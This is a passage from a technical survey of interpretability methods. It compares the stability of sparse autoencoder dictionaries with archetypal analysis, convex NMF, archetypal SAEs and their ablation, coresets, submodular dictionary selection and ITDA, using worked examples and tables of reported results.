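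Changing the data is a harder test than changing the random start. When Cahill and colleagues resampled their data, PCA's patterns varied more than staNMF's. Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Song and colleagues resampled their data, so their scores don't show how much the atoms depend on the particular text. A pattern can pass this test without being meaningful. One of the 11 stable patterns in the mouse brain appears to represent noise across the whole brain, so Cahill and colleagues treat stability as a minimum requirement for interpretation.

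Two runs can disagree even when both match the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data from only 80 true features. The SAEs matched the true dictionary well (0.95) but agreed less with each other (0.77). The first score counts only the best 80 atoms, while the second also includes the surplus atoms, which can duplicate different features in each run. Two SAEs may also split a broad feature in different ways. If a single feature fills a plane, they may place their atoms at different angles within it, and comparing the planes would then show an agreement that comparing atoms misses.

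A dictionary that is too small can produce the same effect if each run finds a different selection of true features. The nine SAEs of Paulo and Belrose allow a rough check. If each run drew its atoms at random from one large pool of true features, and any two runs shared 42% of their atoms, an atom would be missing from all eight other runs with probability 0.58⁸, or about 1%. The observed figure was about 35%, so some atoms must be much easier to find than others. The 42% and 35% figures would both fit if about a third of each run's atoms almost never recurred and the rest recurred in about two thirds of the other runs. The atoms that don't recur could be rare features from a very large pool, accidents of a single run, or a mixture.

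More random starts cannot show whether an atom is an accident or a very rare feature, because both fail to reappear. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside the numbers of dead and duplicate atoms, and testing atoms by intervention. Removing an atom should remove its concept from the model's responses, and activating it alone should produce the matching behaviour. Such a test would give direct evidence of whether the model uses the Supreme Court atom's direction, even if no other SAE ever finds it.

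## Atoms built from data points: archetypes and convex factorization

An SAE can place its atoms anywhere in the space of activations, which may be one reason separate runs find different dictionaries. Archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994, restricts atoms to weighted averages of data points. In 2025, Fel and colleagues built this constraint into an SAE and reported that separate runs then agreed closely. However, those runs all started from the same dictionary, and a June 2026 study tested whether the agreement came from the constraint or from the shared start.

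### Archetypal analysis

Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman's method came from a project to simulate ozone in the lower atmosphere. According to *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025), the computer models often took 24 hours to simulate one day. Researchers could run only a few days of data, so they needed a way to pick representative ones.

For data points x₁, …, xₙ and atoms d₁, …, dₘ, which Cutler and Breiman called archetypes, the method requires

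dⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢⱼ xᵢ, with bᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ bᵢⱼ = 1

xᵢ ≈ Σⱼ zⱼᵢ dⱼ, with zⱼᵢ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zⱼᵢ = 1

and minimizes the total squared error. In matrix form this is X ≈ XBZ, so the dictionary is D = XB.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the smallest filled polygon that contains them. The atoms must lie in the hull of the data, and the reconstructions must lie in the hull of the atoms, so spreading the atoms out lowers the error. Cutler and Breiman proved that the best single atom is the mean of the data. With two or more atoms, up to the number of data points on the hull's boundary, at least one optimal solution has all its atoms on that boundary. Archetypes are therefore extreme cases, unlike k-means cluster centres, which are typical ones.

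Mørup and Hansen showed in 2012 that the solution has no rotation ambiguity if, for every atom, some data point uses only that atom and some data point contributes only to that atom. The first condition, which constrains the codes, is hard to meet for neural networks. A data point that uses only one atom has a strength of 1 on it, so its reconstruction is the atom itself, whereas SAEs typically use dozens of atoms per token.

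Another problem with overcomplete dictionaries is that the codes are no longer unique once there are more than d + 1 archetypes in d dimensions, since d + 1 are enough to express any point in their hull. The centre of a square, for example, is halfway between either pair of opposite corners. Alcacer and colleagues describe having more than d + 1 archetypes as atypical for archetypal analysis, which usually finds a few archetypes in high-dimensional data, but it is normal for SAEs.

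### Convex and semi-nonnegative factorization

*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced semi-NMF and convex NMF. Semi-NMF requires only the codes to be nonnegative, while convex NMF also requires each atom to be a weighted average of data points. Unlike archetypal analysis, convex NMF lets the codes sum to any amount, so a reconstruction can lie anywhere in the cone of the atoms (the set of their nonnegative combinations).

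To see the difference, take the data points (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), where the third is the sum of the other two, and fit them with two atoms:

| Method | Atoms | Codes | A best pair of atoms | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | Anywhere | Nonnegative | (1, −1) and (0, 1), among many | 0 |
| NMF | Nonnegative | Nonnegative | (1, 0) and (0, 1), among many | 0 |
| Convex NMF | In the hull of the data | Nonnegative | (2, 1) and (1, 2) only | 0 |
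| Archetypal analysis | In the hull of the data | Nonnegative, sum to 1 | (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 3) only | 1 |

Convex NMF removes the ambiguity of NMF in this example. To reconstruct (2, 1) and (1, 2) exactly, the two atoms must be at least as far apart in angle as those points, and the only such pair in the convex hull is the points themselves.

Archetypal analysis cannot fit the three points exactly with two atoms, because weighted averages of two atoms lie on a line segment and the points do not. A third atom at (3, 3) would bring the error to zero, but (3, 3) would then have its own atom instead of being the sum of the other two. Using weighted averages makes sense when codes are proportions, such as the fractions of different chemicals in a sample, but it doesn't suit superposition, where two active features add up.

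Convex NMF and archetypal analysis share the same constraint on atoms, and *Near-Convex Archetypal Analysis* (De Handschutter, Gillis and colleagues, 2019) describes convex NMF as another name for archetypal analysis. But the two methods find different atoms in this example, so convex NMF is not simply archetypal analysis under a new name.

A unique factorization can also be wrong. Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every data point is a mixture of both. Neither atom lies in the convex hull of the data, so convex NMF cannot find them.

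### When the optimization problem is convex

In convex NMF, "convex" describes where the atoms lie. The optimization problem is still non-convex, as in other forms of dictionary learning, and *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls* (2014) points out that archetypal analysis may therefore have many local minima.

Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, made the problem itself convex. Averaging two good dictionaries can give a useless one, as the previous section showed for two that differ only in the order of their atoms. Bach and colleagues therefore optimized the reconstruction X̂ = DZ instead of D and Z. They minimized the reconstruction error plus λ times the penalty

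‖X̂‖_D = min Σⱼ ‖dⱼ‖ · ‖zⱼ‖,

where zⱼ holds the strengths of atom j across the whole dataset. The minimum is over every way of writing X̂ as a product, with any number of atoms. To average two reconstructions, we can put the atoms of both into one larger dictionary and halve their strengths. This costs no more than the average of the two original penalties, which makes the problem convex, but it works only if the dictionary can grow.

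Any local minimum of this problem is also a global one. However, Bach and colleagues list three caveats:

- Computing the penalty can take exponential time.
- The best solution may need an unlimited number of atoms.
- Splitting X̂ into atoms and codes can itself have many local minima.

The guarantee therefore covers the reconstruction and not the atoms, which are what interpretability researchers want.

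If ‖zⱼ‖ is the L1 norm and the number of atoms is unlimited, one optimal dictionary for the convex version contains every data point, scaled to length 1. A combination of length-1 atoms with total strength s has length at most s, so an exact code for x must have a total strength of at least ‖x‖. A single atom pointing along x achieves that minimum. This is the extreme case of feature splitting, and in an SAE only the finite size of the dictionary prevents it.

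Bach and colleagues avoided this solution by also penalizing the L2 norm of the strengths. On artificial data, their convex method did worse than ordinary dictionary learning when the codes were very sparse and the dictionary was small, but better in other settings.

### The archetypal SAE

Fel and colleagues kept the SAE's encoder and changed only how it represents the dictionary. Building the atoms from all the activations would require a weight for every pair of atom and activation, and their datasets had more than 100 million activations. They instead built the atoms from a smaller fixed set C, made up of 32,000 k-means centroids:

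D = WC, where W has no negative entries and each of its rows sums to 1.

Atoms and centroids are rows here, not columns. Training adjusts W and the encoder. At each step, the method uses a ReLU to set negative weights in W to zero, then rescales each row to sum to 1.

The paper openly borrows from Cutler and Breiman, naming them in its abstract and restating their constraint, but it uses only half of their method. Its codes come from an ordinary SAE encoder and do not sum to 1, so the model is closer to convex NMF than to archetypal analysis. Alcacer and colleagues add that its atoms need not be extreme, because nothing pushes them outward and the centroids are themselves averages. Mørup and Hansen's uniqueness result therefore does not automatically apply.

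### Loosening the constraint

Centroids lie inside the hull of the data, so atoms built from them may be unable to reach the most extreme activations. If the centroids were (1.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.9), no nonnegative combination of them would give (2, 1). Fel and colleagues therefore added a correction to each atom:

D = WC + Λ, where each row of Λ has length at most δ.

In this example, a δ of 0.15 would be enough to move the first atom to (2, 1). The result is called a relaxed archetypal SAE, or RA-SAE.

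De Handschutter and colleagues had loosened the same constraint in 2019 because it raised the reconstruction error. Their method still requires the weights of each atom to sum to 1, but lets them fall to −ε. It also builds the atoms from a small set of p points, typically two to ten times the number of atoms, to save computation. They proved that allowing negative weights has the same effect as first moving every point y away from the average ȳ of the set,

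y → y + pε(y − ȳ),

and then taking ordinary weighted averages. With the points (2, 1) and (1, 2) and ε = 1, this gives (3, 0) and (0, 3). The true directions in the earlier example are then available again.

In their tests, the extra room mattered when no data point was a pure example of an atom. On noiseless artificial data with seven atoms, where no atom could make up more than 80% of a data point, a method that picked data points as atoms had an average angular error of 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 0.37 for near-convex archetypal analysis. When the data could contain pure examples of every atom, picking data points was almost exact.

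Other relaxations are even older. In 2012, Mørup and Hansen let the weights of an atom sum to slightly more or less than 1. This would not help an SAE, because it only rescales the atom, and the codes can already compensate for that. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis* (2017) trades reconstruction error against the distance between the atoms and the convex hull of the data. This is the closest match to an RA-SAE, which limits that distance instead of penalizing it.

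Fel and colleagues present Λ as their own proposal and cite none of these relaxations when introducing it, which doesn't show whether they knew of them. The near-convex method also has an advantage over Λ, because its weights still show how each atom is built from data points.

### Results on vision models

Fel and colleagues compared several methods on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, using 2,000 atoms and codes with 90% of entries zero. To measure stability, they matched atoms one-to-one between runs and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs.

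| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance from the nearest activation (1 − cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Standard SAE (L1) | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The RA-SAE appeared to combine the accuracy of a TopK SAE with the stability of convex NMF.

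The standard SAE was more stable than the TopK SAE here, as Paulo and Belrose also found on GPT-2. Neither SAE had dead atoms, and both were trained on the same activations at the same target sparsity. This is close to the fair test needed in Paulo and Belrose's dispute with Song and colleagues, although it covers only one vision model.

For TopK SAEs, the paper takes a stability of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts recur in a second run and the other half are new and orthogonal. The average alone doesn't show this, because it would also be 0.5 if every atom were 60 degrees from its partner and none recurred. If an atom counts as shared when its cosine with its partner is at least 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose used, an average of 0.542 is compatible with any share from none to 77%.

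The choice of cut-off matters too. Fel and colleagues give the example of a rabbit atom with no counterpart in another run, where its best match has a cosine of 0.58. Yet Song and colleagues found that pairs above 0.58 in language models had similar explanations on average. The full distribution of cosines would be much more informative than the average.

Two further tests did not depend on agreement between runs. The first compared atoms with the directions image classifiers use to recognize classes. With 32,000 atoms on ResNet50, the average best cosine was 0.31 for a TopK SAE and 0.62 for an RA-SAE with δ = 1.

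The other test used collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each SAE as many atoms as the set had objects. The researchers checked how well a single atom could detect each object. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 81% for a TopK SAE and about 95% for both archetypal versions. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the improvement is larger than it looks. The strict archetypal SAE did well even though no collage showed an object alone, so the lack of pure examples was less of an obstacle than the two-dimensional example suggests, at least with so few atoms.

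### How much the hull restricts an SAE

Fel and colleagues support their stability results with a bound. If two datasets A and A′ differ by at most ε, their archetypal dictionaries of m atoms differ by at most

√m · ε + 2√m · min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For identical datasets, ε is zero but the second term remains. The bound then says only that neither dictionary can extend further than the data, so two runs could still find completely different atoms. An ordinary SAE with atoms of length 1 satisfies a similar bound, 2√m, without any archetypal constraint.

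The constraint is also weaker than it appears if the data span the whole space and are centred, meaning that the mean activation has been subtracted from every activation. It then limits the length of the atoms but not their direction. Zero is the average of the centred data points, so it lies inside their hull, and a short enough step from zero in any direction stays inside. An archetypal SAE can therefore use a short atom in any direction and make up for its length with a large strength.

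Centring the three points of the earlier example gives (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which form a triangle around the origin. Their convex hull contains (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which point along the true atoms, but it also contains short atoms in every other direction. Any three atoms that surround the origin fit the data exactly, so centring brings back the ambiguity that convex NMF had removed. The same applies to k-means centroids, because their average, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of the data, which centring moves to the origin.

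In archetypal analysis, the codes sum to 1, so shifting all the data by the same amount shifts the atoms with them and leaves every weight unchanged. The SAE lost this property because its codes are no longer constrained to sum to 1.

Fel and colleagues say they standardized each coordinate of their activations, which includes centring. If so, the hull in their experiments excluded no direction, even without Λ. The constraint could still affect training, since gradient descent may have trouble reaching solutions that combine short atoms with large strengths. But it cannot make the best dictionary unique by excluding the alternatives.

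### Starting points in archetypal analysis

Users of archetypal analysis already knew that the result depends on the starting atoms. Cutler and Breiman started from randomly chosen data points and advised against starting with atoms too close together. Mørup and Hansen later proposed FurthestSum, which repeatedly picks the data point with the largest total distance from those already chosen. It became one of the default methods, but other researchers found that it could pick redundant points, and two studies got better results from randomly chosen points.

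Mair and Sjölund (2023), in *Archetypal Analysis++*, made the first broad comparison of starting methods. Their own method, AA++, works as follows:

1. Pick the first atom at random from the data points.
2. For every data point, compute the squared distance to the hull of the atoms chosen so far.
3. Pick the next atom at random, with probability proportional to that squared distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough atoms.

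They proved that each new atom AA++ chooses lowers the error at least as much, on average, as one chosen uniformly at random. They tested it on 15 datasets with 15 to 100 archetypes, using 15 or 30 random seeds for each setting. AA++ almost always gave the lowest error, and random starts and FurthestSum often still had clearly higher errors after 30 rounds of optimization. Standardizing the data often made FurthestSum worse but did not affect AA++.

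Mair and Sjölund measured error but did not measure whether different runs found the same archetypes. If the starting point still influences the result after training, runs with the same starting point may find the same archetypes only because they share it.

### Removing the constraint and keeping the start

The SAE of Fel and colleagues initializes W to the identity matrix, so its starting atoms are the centroids, which were the same in every run. Brzozowski and Chung point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that only the encoder's initial weights and the order of the data differed between runs. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started with different random dictionaries.

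Brzozowski and Chung ran two ablations to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. In one, they took an archetypal SAE, froze W and removed the limit on Λ, so the atoms started at the centroids but could move freely. In the other, they started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centroids. They used DINOv2 activations for images of rabbits, from a public notebook by Fel and colleagues, and activations from the middle layer of Pythia-160M. The distances below are 1 minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching, so lower means better agreement.

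| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal without the constraint, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The last two rows are identical because, without the constraint, the archetypal SAE is a TopK SAE written differently. Their agreement confirms that the code works as intended, but the two rows count as a single piece of evidence.

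Giving an ordinary SAE the same starting dictionary in each run reduced the distance between the learned dictionaries on DINOv2 from 0.433 to 0.068. Adding the archetypal constraint, with the same starting dictionary, raised the distance to 0.243 and made reconstruction worse. The constraint was therefore not necessary for the runs to agree, and it seems to have reduced their agreement.

A distance of 0.068 does not show that the data determine the atoms, because the runs started at distance zero. Their atoms may have moved to similar places or hardly moved at all. Comparing the final atoms with the centroids would help distinguish these cases.

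### Runs that start apart

The more informative test is whether runs with different starting dictionaries move closer together. Brzozowski and Chung tested this by training SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 50 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations and measuring the average distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run. They gave the archetypal runs the same centroids but different random values for W and Λ. The distance between two such runs began at about 0.88, roughly what we would expect for unrelated directions, and fell to about 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, it fell to about 0.17.

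The archetypal runs converged, but more slowly than the unconstrained ones, even though they shared a set of centroids. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that the constraint stabilizes training. However, the random start may have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. If W spreads its weight evenly over thousands of centroids, WC places every atom close to their average, which is near zero after centring. The atoms would then depend mostly on Λ at first. This could delay convergence without changing the solutions the runs eventually reach.

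The archetypal runs with identical starts are harder to interpret. Brzozowski and Chung report that the distance between them stayed at zero throughout this experiment, but their ablation on the same model gave a distance of 0.170. The two experiments used different text, amounts of training and distance measures, and they do not explain why the results differ. In either case, these runs cannot show convergence because they started out identical.

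### Centring and the remaining evidence

Brzozowski and Chung also argue that an offset in the activations, like the one they found in Pythia-160M, inflated the original stability scores. In DINOv2, the average cosine between centroids was about 0.30 before centring and almost exactly zero afterwards.

Fel and colleagues report standardizing their activations, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library. Results from the notebook are therefore uncentred, though the published results may have been centred.

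The RA-SAE dictionary's stable rank of 5.9, reported in the original paper, is also consistent with an offset. It means that a single direction accounted for 1/5.9, or about 17%, of the total squared length of the dictionary's atoms, compared with 0.7% in the TopK dictionary. Fel and colleagues interpret a low stable rank as a sign of meaningful structure, but a shared offset would also lower it. However, an offset of that size could explain only a small part of a stability of 0.93, and the shared start is a much better explanation. Brzozowski and Chung's own comparisons used centred data, so they don't depend on this criticism.

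Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that their experiments are narrow. They used one class of images and one layer of one language model, and did not vary the settings. The ablations ran for 20 passes through the data, and longer training could change the ranking of the methods. They also did not retest convex NMF, so its stability of 0.93 may have a different cause, possibly that many of its atoms were nearly identical and therefore easy to match. Its coherence was 0.999, but one such pair is enough to produce that figure.

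They also leave open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability. Keeping atoms close to real activations may make them easier to interpret, and the collage and classifier results remain valid. But those tests did not include a TopK SAE initialized from the centroids, so they cannot separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the initialization either.

AA++ suggests a better test of both claims. It picks its starting points at random, so every run could begin from real activations without sharing a dictionary with the others. If archetypal SAEs still agreed more closely across runs than ordinary SAEs initialized the same way, the difference would be due to the constraint.

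## Working from a small subset of the data: coresets and selected examples

Fel and colleagues had too many activations to use them all, so they built the archetypal SAE's atoms from 32,000 k-means centroids. Clustering researchers had already worked out how to shrink a dataset while bounding the resulting error, and two of them extended the idea to archetypal analysis in 2019. In 2025, interpretability researchers tried the more drastic option of using single data points as atoms, which signal-processing researchers had tried earlier.

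### What a coreset guarantees

Let E(D) be the total squared error of a dictionary D on the full dataset. In k-means, a point's error is its squared distance to the nearest atom. In archetypal analysis, it is the squared distance to the nearest point in the convex hull of the atoms. A coreset is a small subset of the data with a weight on each point, and Ê(D) is the weighted sum of the errors of those points. The standard definition requires

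|E(D) − Ê(D)| ≤ ε E(D)

for every dictionary of at most m atoms. A dictionary that fits the coreset well must then fit the full dataset almost as well. *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning* (2017) cites coresets for k-means, PCA, least-squares regression and logistic regression, among others.

The usual way to build a coreset is importance sampling. It draws s points at random, choosing point x with probability q(x), and gives each drawn point the weight 1/(s·q(x)). Points more likely to be drawn get less weight, so Ê(D) equals E(D) on average. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies.

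For example, the points −1, −1, −1 and 3 have mean 0. A single atom at the mean has a total squared error of 12, of which 9 comes from the last point. Two uniform draws, each with weight 2, give an estimate of 4, 20 or 36. If q is instead proportional to the squared distance from the mean, the last point has probability 3/4 and weight 2/3, and each of the others has probability 1/12 and weight 6. Every draw then contributes 6, so the estimate is always 12. For other dictionaries the estimate still varies, but usually less than with uniform draws.

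### Coresets for archetypal analysis

Some k-means coresets take as many passes over the data to build as there are clusters. *Scalable k-Means Clustering via Lightweight Coresets* (Bachem, Lucic and Krause, 2017) describes a method that needs only two passes, in exchange for a looser guarantee. The method draws points from an even mixture of uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to squared distance from the mean.

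Mair and Brefeld (2019) adapted this method in *Coresets for Archetypal Analysis*. The convex hull of the atoms contains the atoms, so the nearest point in the hull is never farther from a data point than the nearest atom. The archetypal error of a dictionary is therefore at most its k-means error. They conclude that every coreset for k-means is also a coreset for archetypal analysis.

This conclusion doesn't follow under the standard definition, because a coreset has to preserve the error, not just keep it below some limit. For example, if the data points are (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), dropping the last one and doubling the weight of (0, 0) changes the k-means error by less than 3%, wherever we put two atoms. But with archetypes at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the archetypal error falls from 0.0001 to zero, a change of 100%.

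The absolute change is tiny, however, and the paper's main theorem limits only the absolute change. The theorem applies to this algorithm:

1. In a first pass over the data, compute the mean.
2. In a second pass, compute every point's squared distance from the mean, and add these up to get V.
3. Draw s points, each with probability equal to its squared distance divided by V, and weight them as above.

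Mair and Brefeld leave out the uniform half of the mixture because archetypes lie on the boundary of the data, where points far from the mean matter most. They prove that if

s ≥ c (d m log m + log(1/p)) / ε²,

where c is an unspecified constant, then with probability at least 1 − p the two errors differ by at most εV. This holds for all dictionaries of at most m atoms whose hull contains the mean.

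The sampling works because the hull is required to contain the mean. No point's error can then exceed its squared distance from the mean, so each draw contributes between 0 and V/s to the estimate. For one dictionary chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of bounded random quantities, gives ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence from 185 draws, whatever d and m are. The term d m log m comes from covering all dictionaries at once, which is necessary because training searches among them.

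A second theorem states that the best archetypes for the coreset have at most 2εV more error on the full data than the best possible archetypes. If ε = 0.1 and the best possible archetypes explain 90% of the variance, those from the coreset explain at least 70%.

### How small samples did in practice

Mair and Brefeld tested the method on four datasets. The table shows results for 25 archetypes and subsets of 5,000 points, averaged over 50 runs. The percentages show how much higher the error on the full data is when the archetypes are learned from a subset instead of all the data.

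| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | Uniform sample | Lightweight coreset | Archetypal coreset | Speed-up, archetypal coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 581,012 | 54 | 94.6% | 80.6% | 79.1% | 111× |
| Song | 515,345 | 90 | 31.7% | 17.7% | 12.4% | 39× |
| Ijcnn1 | 49,990 | 22 | 4.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 6× |
| Pose | 35,832 | 48 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 4× |

Leaving out the uniform half clearly helped only on Song. With subsets of 1,000 points, the lightweight coreset did slightly better on Pose, and uniform sampling had the lowest average error on Ijcnn1. On Covertype, even the best subset greatly increased the error.

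The theorem explains little of this. With c set to 1 and ε = 0.1, it requires about 724,000 draws for Song, more than the dataset contains. With 5,000 draws, ε would be about 1.2. Any ε of 1 or more guarantees nothing, because both errors lie between 0 and V and so can never differ by more than V.

### Centroids or distant points

Fel and colleagues chose k-means centroids because they worked best among five ways of reducing the activations to a smaller set. They ran the comparison on DINOv2, using an archetypal SAE without the relaxation term Λ. The alternatives were two outlier-detection methods (isolation forests and the local outlier factor), a one-class support vector machine, and the convex hull of the activations after projection onto ten principal components. None of the five was a random sample, uniform or weighted. Only the convex hull method was clearly meant to keep extreme points,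 and it looked for them in only ten dimensions. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether a coreset would have done better.

In a coreset method, the subset replaces the full data in the loss. An archetypal SAE still trains on all the activations and uses the smaller set only to build its atoms, so a coreset's weights would have no role, though the choice of points could still matter.

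With about 250 million DINOv2 activations, each of the 32,000 centroids is the average of about 7,800. If a feature is active in 1% of a cluster, it appears in the centroid at 1% of its usual strength. A sampled activation keeps the feature at full strength, though mixed with whatever else was active at that position. Fel and colleagues justify the relaxation term Λ, whose length is at most δ for each atom, on the grounds that it is hard to find all the extreme points of a large dataset. But Λ also has to compensate for averaging, which pulls the hull inwards. Using real activations far from the mean would avoid that problem. A sample of 32,000 would still miss most of the extreme points, so some relaxation would probably still be useful.

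The classifier test from the previous section gives some idea of how much Λ does. These are the average best cosines between class directions and atoms:

| Vision model | 512 atoms, no Λ | 512 atoms, δ = 1 | 32,000 atoms, no Λ | 32,000 atoms, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ViT | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ResNet50 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

On ConvNeXt and ViT, a loose constraint helped large dictionaries and hurt small ones. If the activations were centred, the hull of the centroids already allowed atoms in every direction, so the gain must have come from easier training, not from directions Λ added.

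Sampling by distance may also help less in high dimensions. If the 768 coordinates of a standardized activation were independent and Gaussian, its squared distance from the mean would typically vary by only about 5%, and the sampling would be almost uniform. Real activations are less regular than that, but the 2019 experiments don't show by how much, because their data had at most 90 dimensions.

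### Whether the old guarantee would have helped

Fel and colleagues cite no papers on coresets, including Mair and Brefeld's, although they cite a 2010 paper by Kersting and colleagues on convex NMF for massive datasets. The theorem would have helped them little. For 2,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, d m log m is about 11.7 million. With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 1.2 billion draws, nearly five times the number of activations in one pass through their data. With 32,000 draws, ε would be about 19. The theorem also assumes that each code sums to 1, but SAE codes do not.

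The sampling algorithm might have been more useful than the theorem. A standard k-means iteration compares each activation with all 32,000 centroids, while each pass of the sampling algorithm compares it with at most one point, the mean. Testing a distance-weighted sample as a sixth method would therefore have taken very little compute.

### Selecting atoms from a list of candidates

*Submodular Dictionary Selection for Sparse Representation* (Krause and Cevher, 2010) treats dictionary learning as selection from a given list of candidate vectors. The goal is to choose the m candidates that best reconstruct a set of signals, using at most k of them for each signal. F(D) measures the quality of a dictionary D as the average reduction in squared error. A greedy algorithm starts with an empty dictionary and repeatedly adds the candidate that increases F the most.

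Greedy selection works well if F is submodular, meaning that adding an atom to a dictionary never helps more than adding it to a subset of that dictionary. Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Krause and Cevher proved that F is submodular up to an error of 4kμ, where μ is the coherence of the candidates.

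They proposed two versions of the algorithm. SDS-OMP computes the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit. SDS-MA ignores overlap and takes the k atoms with the largest squared inner products, much like a TopK encoder with W = Dᵀ. It is far faster and has the better guarantee:

F(selected) ≥ 0.63 F(best) − 1.63 kμ.

Because F is at most 1 here, this guarantees nothing once kμ exceeds 0.39. With 20 active atoms, μ would have to be below about 0.019, which is roughly the Welch bound calculated earlier for Gemma-2-2B. A list of real activations would be far more coherent because it would contain many near-duplicates.

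As with coresets, SDS-OMP did better than its guarantee. In one test, Krause and Cevher included a 64-atom dictionary in a list of 245 candidates with a coherence of 0.5, and generated 100 signals from five dictionary atoms each. It found all 64 atoms in each of 50 trials, even though kμ was 2.5.

Later researchers improved the theory and the speed. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular Meets Spectral*, strengthened the guarantees by directly measuring how close an objective is to submodular. *Revisiting Matching Pursuit* (2023) argues that the earlier guarantees weaken as the dictionary grows, regardless of the number of signals, and proves that greedy selection reaches the full 63% for a related objective. Fujii and Soma (2018), in *Fast greedy algorithms for dictionary selection with generalized sparsity constraints*, introduced Replacement OMP, which keeps a current code for every signal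 and lets each new atom replace at most one atom in each code. It reconstructed image patches about as well as K-SVD in much less time, though the test used only 256 candidate atoms in 64 dimensions.

Fujii and Soma point out that such guarantees, unlike the identifiability theorems, need no assumptions about how the data arose. But the guarantees cover only reconstruction, not recovery of the true features.

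Krause and Cevher's candidates were standard mathematical waveforms, not data. Fujii and Soma mention another use, media summarization, in which the atoms must be data points. They cite 2012 work by Cong and colleagues on summarizing home videos this way.

### Activations as atoms

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, applied a similar idea to language models. ITDA builds its dictionary as follows:

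1. Start with a few common activations as atoms.
2. Take the next activation and compute its code by matching pursuit, with a fixed number of atoms.
3. If the squared error exceeds a threshold τ, scale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.
4. Repeat for the rest of the data, and remove duplicates.

There is no gradient descent, and τ determines the size of the dictionary. Each atom is also labeled by the text and token that produced it.

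ITDA's dictionary depends on the order of the data, which Leask and colleagues suspect could be very important. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), τ is 0.1, the dictionary starts empty, and codes may use two atoms. If the activations arrive in the order (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), the first two become atoms and reconstruct the third, so ITDA finds the true features. If (1, 1) arrives first, followed by (1, 0) and (0, 1), matching pursuit leaves an error above τ each time, and all three become atoms. OMP would instead reconstruct (0, 1) exactly as (1, 1) minus (1, 0), and the dictionary would never include the second feature. The paper's text specifies matching pursuit, but its pseudocode for training names OMP.

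ITDA's main advantage is that it needs much less data and training time than an SAE. It reached its best performance after about 1.2 million tokens, whereas the SAEs in the comparison had trained on hundreds of millions. On GPT-2 Small, training took about 8 minutes, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At the time, the largest model with openly available SAEs had 27 billion parameters.

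ITDA dictionaries were less accurate than the best SAEs. Leask and colleagues measured accuracy by replacing a model's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions and checking how well the model still predicted text. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues don't recommend ITDA as a general replacement for SAEs.

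One likely reason is that an activation rarely contains only one feature. ITDA cannot separate the features in it unless some other activation contains them alone. Picking data points as atoms had the same weakness in the 2019 tests of near-convex archetypal analysis. This mixing of features also makes the labels less reliable. One atom from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model came from the word "a", but it responded to offers of help with homework, the subject of the surrounding text.

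The labels are more useful for comparing models. Two networks represent the same token with different vectors, so their atoms cannot be compared directly, but their lists of labels can. Leask and colleagues measured similarity as the number of shared labels divided by the number that appear in either list. They used this to match layers between copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts:

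| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| ITDA labels | 88% | 89% |
| Similarity to randomly chosen activations | 87% | 78% |
| CKA, a standard similarity measure | 69% | 61% |

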